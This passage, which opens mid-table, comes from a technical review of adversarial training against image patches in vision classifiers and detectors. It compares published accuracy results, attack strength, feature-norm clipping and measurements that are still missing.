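| Wu and colleagues, faces | 10% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 41.2% | 97.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, American signs | 10% | 98.4% | 94.7% | 58.6% | 88.4% |
| Rao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
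| Rao and colleagues, German signs | 6% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1.2% | 89.4% |
| Gittings and colleagues, ImageNet, VGG-19 | 10% | 69.2% | About the same | 4.1% | 41.0% |
| Gittings and colleagues, ImageNet, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10% | 78.8% | 80.3% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Metzen and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 14% | 55% | 59% | 2% | 53% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because Rao's are for image-specific patches and count an image as lost if any of 33 attempts succeeded, while the others are for universal patches. Wu's universal patches were also fairly weak, since the researchers optimised them on only 27 photographs of faces or 15 of signs.

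Training on patches lowers accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, except on Wu's traffic signs. Training against faint noise usually lowers it more. When Metzen's group trained the same network against faint universal noise, its clean accuracy fell from 55% to 48%. Rao and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that patched images are so unlike ordinary ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with the rest of the task.

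### Robustness and the attacker's effort

Training on patches can make damaging patches harder to find without eliminating them, so a network can seem robust if the attack uses too few optimisation steps. Rao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with randomly placed patches, each optimised for 25 steps. Patches optimised for 100 steps then caused an error rate of 18.1%, but patches optimised for 1,000 steps raised it to 57.2%.

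The number of steps spent optimising each patch during training also matters. A network trained on randomly placed patches optimised for 50 steps instead of 25 had an error rate of 35.7% under the strongest attack tested. The network trained with fully optimised positions, but only 25 steps, had a rate of 45.1%. On CIFAR-10, a longer search for the pixels reduced error more than a search for the position did, while the reverse was true on the German traffic signs.

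Metzen's group found a similar weakness in an earlier method that updates a single patch during training. A network trained this way had 41% accuracy against patches that started from random noise but only 9% against patches that started from pieces of real images. The group's own method had the same problem when its library started from noise, with 56% accuracy against one kind of attack and 23% against the strongest. Because training can hide the gradients that guide an attacker without making the network safer, they also tried an attack that uses no gradients. The fully trained network kept 56.9% accuracy under that attack, and the ordinary one 4.8%, so hidden gradients probably don't explain the improvement.

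### The wrong answers that remain

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between a patch that makes the network predict the patch's class and one that only makes the prediction wrong. Gittings and colleagues report both outcomes. They used Brown's method to make patches for the original VGG-19, then made new ones for the trained network, and placed them at random in 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The last column below gives the remainder.

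| Network and patches | Patch area | Correct class | Patch's class | Another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 4.1% | 91.0% | 4.9% |
| Trained, old patches | 10% | 64.2% | 1.2% | 34.6% |
| Trained, new patches | 10% | 41.0% | 5.3% | 53.7% |
| Untrained | 25% | 0.6% | 99.0% | 0.4% |
| Trained, old patches | 25% | 49.5% | 3.1% | 47.4% |
| Trained, new patches | 25% | 14.7% | 38.5% | 46.8% |

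With patches covering 10% of the image, training reduced the share of photographs in which the network predicted the patch's class from 91% to 5.3%. But the trained network classified only 41% of the photographs correctly.

The old patches hide as much of a photograph as the new ones, so they can be used to estimate roughly how much of this loss comes from occlusion. The trained network classified 64.2% of photographs correctly with an old patch. If its clean accuracy stayed near 69%, hiding a tenth of the photograph lowered accuracy by at most about five percentage points. The new patches lowered it by another 23 points, and that loss must come from their content. About 19 of those 23 points were photographs misclassified as something other than the attacker's target class.

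Brown's objective helps explain how a patch trained for "wallaby" can cause a different error. The log probability of "wallaby" rises when its own logit increases or a high-scoring rival's logit falls, so training favours both changes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a photograph gives "great white shark" a logit of 10, "tiger shark" 8.5 and "wallaby" 2. If training limits the patch to adding 4 to "wallaby", but the patch can still take 3 from "great white shark" and 1 from "tiger shark", the logits become 7, 7.5 and 6, and the network predicts "tiger shark".

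If this is what happens, the network's remaining errors should mostly be predictions of classes similar to the right one, because those already scored almost as high. The paper doesn't list the classes the network predicted, which would help show whether the patch still weakens the scene's evidence or adds evidence for something unrelated.

Training on patches increased the area a patch needs to take over the prediction, but larger patches can still do so. New patches covering 25% of the image change the prediction to their class in 38.5% of photographs, even though the generator produced patches of up to that size during training. The other two networks show the same pattern, with rates below 5% for the smaller patches and between 18% and 33% for the larger ones.

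Gittings and colleagues ran a less severe test with a printed patch. They took 126 photographs of a "potpie" patch on or near objects from 47 classes. VGG-19 without patch training classified 84 of the photographs as "potpie" and 9 correctly. With patch training, it classified 5 as "potpie" and 71 correctly. The paper mentions only one patch for this test, so the result probably shows resistance to a patch made before the training.

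### What may have changed inside the network

At least four internal changes could produce these results. The network may respond less to the textures found in patches. It may have learned to detect patches and discount them. It may rely more on the rest of the scene, or its feature vectors may have become shorter. These changes could have occurred together, and the evidence for each is indirect.

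There is fairly good evidence that training on patches changes how a network responds to texture. Metzen and colleagues note that the strongest patches for less robust networks often resemble the target class. One looks enough like an orange to explain the network's prediction, and another has the markings of a fire salamander. The strongest patches they found for the fully trained network resemble nothing recognisable, and patches made for the other networks don't fool it. A small, exaggerated likeness of a class no longer seems to be enough to make it predict that class. In Gittings's training, the generator's later patches gradually became less effective against the original network, so the patterns that fool a network also change as it learns.

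Training raised VGG-19's accuracy on real photographs of the ten target classes from 61.6% to 90.8%, so the network hasn't simply learned to predict those classes less often. It must be separating real objects from the patches that imitate them. But the loss gave double weight to real photographs of those classes, so the network may also predict them too often for other photographs.

This separation is compatible with a learned patch detector, which might respond to a patch's hard edge or saturated colours and suppress nearby evidence. This could be tested directly by giving an adversarial patch a soft edge, or by putting the same hard edge around a picture of a real object. If the network suppresses evidence from anything with such an edge, the real object should also have little effect on the prediction.

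Gittings and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps for a photograph of a great white shark with a wallaby patch. A VGG-19 not trained on patches classifies the photograph as "wallaby", and its map for that class highlights the patch. Its map for "great white shark" still highlights the visible part of the shark, which suggests that the patch outweighed the shark's features without erasing them. The network trained on patches classifies the photograph as "great white shark", and its map for that class covers the shark but not the patch. These maps come from one photograph, and Grad-CAM can misplace the evidence in VGG networks. The paper also doesn't state whether the researchers remade the patch for the trained network. If they didn't, the trained network's map shows only that an old patch has stopped working.

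Greater reliance on the rest of the scene can't be the whole explanation. Rao and colleagues trained a network on images with patches of random pixels, which hide part of the scene but don't favour any class. Under their strongest attack, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.9%, compared with 100% for the ordinary network. Training on random patches helped more against a weaker attack, in which patches optimised for only ten steps caused a 55% error rate instead of 97%. On German traffic signs, it lowered the error rate under the strongest attack from 98.8% to 79.9%. Training with hidden regions therefore helps a little, but the network also has to train on patches that push it towards a wrong answer.

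Patch training can also weaken a patch's effect on distant parts of the image. Metzen's group trained a traffic-light detector with patches that covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a light. When they attacked the ordinary detector, recall, the share of real lights it finds, fell from 47% to 37%. For the version trained with patches that started as pieces of real images, recall fell only from 45% to 42%. Both versions had the same theoretical receptive field, so training must have changed how the detector uses it. The ordinary detector's main problem was reporting lights that didn't exist, and patch training removed most of those errors. Under attack, mean average precision was 9 out of 100 for the ordinary detector and 38 for the patch-trained one, compared with 41 for both without a patch.

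### Clipping a patch-trained network

None of the training papers reports the length of feature vectors. The closest evidence is a comparison by Yu and colleagues, who combined Wu's training with feature norm clipping in a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. They used Brown's method to optimise universal "dog" patches against each version.

| Version of ResNet-110 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
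| Ordinary | 94.1% | 28.1% |
| Patch training | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| Clipping | 92.7% | 54.7% |
| Patch training and clipping | 91.9% | 68.0% |

Clipping raised the accuracy of the network trained on patches by 21 percentage points, not much less than the 27 it added to the ordinary network. This suggests that training had not already shortened the patch's feature vectors, which should have left clipping little to add. Patches made by Karmon's method gave nearly the same results.

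Training on patches and clipping seem to correct largely different errors. The patch lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 66 points. Training recovered 28% of that loss, and clipping recovered 40%. If each method corrected predictions independently of the other, 43% of the loss would remain after both, and accuracy would be about 66%. Measured accuracy with both was 68.0%, slightly above this rough estimate.

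Training can protect a network without shortening any vector, because a long vector is harmless if it favours neither class. Shortening such a vector wouldn't help, though, so the extra 21 points from clipping suggest that the trained network still produced vectors that were both long and harmful, at least on the images that clipping helped. Patch training in this form evidently doesn't limit local responses by itself.

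This inference has two weaknesses. First, clipping also shrinks the gradients that the attacker follows, so part of the 21 points may come from a less successful search for patches. Second, Wu's method trains on rectangles made for single images, which differ from the universal patches in the test. Yu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to that difference, and clipping might have helped less after a stronger form of training.

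Rao's network is a reason to take the second weakness seriously. Universal patches caused error rates of 75% on Rao's ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 72% on Yu's. After training on patches, the rates were 9% and 53%. The patches, their positions and the networks all differed, and Rao and colleagues describe their universal attack only briefly, so the gap may be due as much to the attacks as to the training. Still, clipping could barely improve a network whose error rate is already 9%. Either some forms of patch training do limit the harmful vectors, or Rao's universal attack missed them.

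### Patches unlike those in training

A network can learn to resist patches in one position without learning to resist them elsewhere. Rao and colleagues trained networks with a patch in a fixed position near the top left corner. On German traffic signs, the trained network's error rate was 3.0% for patches in that position and 85.6% for patches placed at random. Training with random positions lowered the error rate for randomly placed patches to 11.3%.

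This failure is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Training that weakened the response to a patch's texture in one corner should have weakened it across the whole image. The network may instead have learned to give less weight to that corner, which it could locate from the edges of the image. A simpler possibility is that training there offered few strong patches to learn from, since patches in the fixed position caused only a 12.5% error rate even in the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, where patches in the fixed position fooled the ordinary network almost every time, the protection partly extended to other positions. Under a limited attack at random positions, the error rate was 99.7% for the ordinary network and 35.3% for the one trained at a single position.

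Resistance to larger patches depends on the task. Wu's face classifier, trained with rectangles covering 10% of the image, was 97% accurate against patches covering 15%, 81% at 20% and 24% at 25%. A version trained with squares placed by the faster search was 92% accurate at 20% but only 31% at 25%. Accuracy on traffic signs declined gradually, from 91% at 5% to 59% at 25%. A patch covering a quarter of the image may hide most of the useful parts of a face, so without a plain square for comparison, the face classifiers' sharp drop at 25% can't be attributed to the patch's content.

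Metzen and colleagues trained with patches of 24 by 24 pixels, and their network outperformed the alternatives at every size below 40 by 40, which covers 39% of a Tiny ImageNet image. Both results show that resistance can extend to patches well above the size used in training.

The shape of the training patch seems to matter less, at least for small patches. Wu and colleagues trained a face classifier only with rectangles and then attacked it with patterned spectacle frames covering 6.5% of the image. It resisted the attack much better than networks trained on faint noise did. In another test, stickers scattered over stop signs lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 100% to 25%, while a classifier trained with rectangles was 90.5% accurate. That test had only 40 stop signs, and the training that made the network more robust also lowered its accuracy across all signs from 98.7% to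 92.5%.

Face masks are a clear exception. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems, that Wu's training fails against patterned masks. Ordinary cloth can't carry fine detail, so they optimised a coarse grid of colours and bent it digitally to fit the face. Such masks differ from the training rectangles in that they are larger, follow the contours of the face, always hide the nose and mouth, and have no fine texture.

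These differences have at least two possible explanations. The network may have learned to ignore fine, patch-like texture, in which case blocks of plain colour could get past that protection. Or it may have learned to use the rest of the face, and a mask leaves too little of it to use. Testing a mask of one plain colour would separate the two, because it should do nearly as much damage only if the second explanation is right. Either way, the result shows that training on rectangles does not protect a network against every localised pattern.

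### Measurements that are still missing

The main evidence on patch training is several years old and comes mostly from small images or from VGG, ResNet and Inception networks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, from 2025, still presents Metzen's method as the way to make training against universal patches computationally practical. It is unclear whether the findings hold for recent convolutional networks with large kernels.

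Neither the four training papers nor Yu's comparison reports the internal measurements that would identify what training changed. The most useful would be the feature-norm ratio, which Yu's group measured at 3.39 in an ordinary ResNet-50. It would have to be measured before and after training, with new patches made for each network. If the ratio fell towards 1.4, the limit for an ordinary picture fragment with vectors of average length, that would mean training limits local responses after all. If it stayed near 3.39 while accuracy rose, the vectors must have turned in a less harmful direction.

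Researchers could use local logits to find where the remaining errors come from. In a network with average pooling, they could add up the true class's local logits under the patch and elsewhere, and compare both sums with those for a grey square. If the true class loses most of its score far from the patch, the patch's effect beyond the area it covers still matters after training. If it loses most of its score under the patch, the remaining errors come more from local evidence against the true class. Gittings's networks would suit this test because patches often make them give a wrong answer without forcing a particular class, although VGG-19 would need a different way of splitting the logit between locations. Later work may already include some of these measurements, and the networks they require don't take much compute to train.
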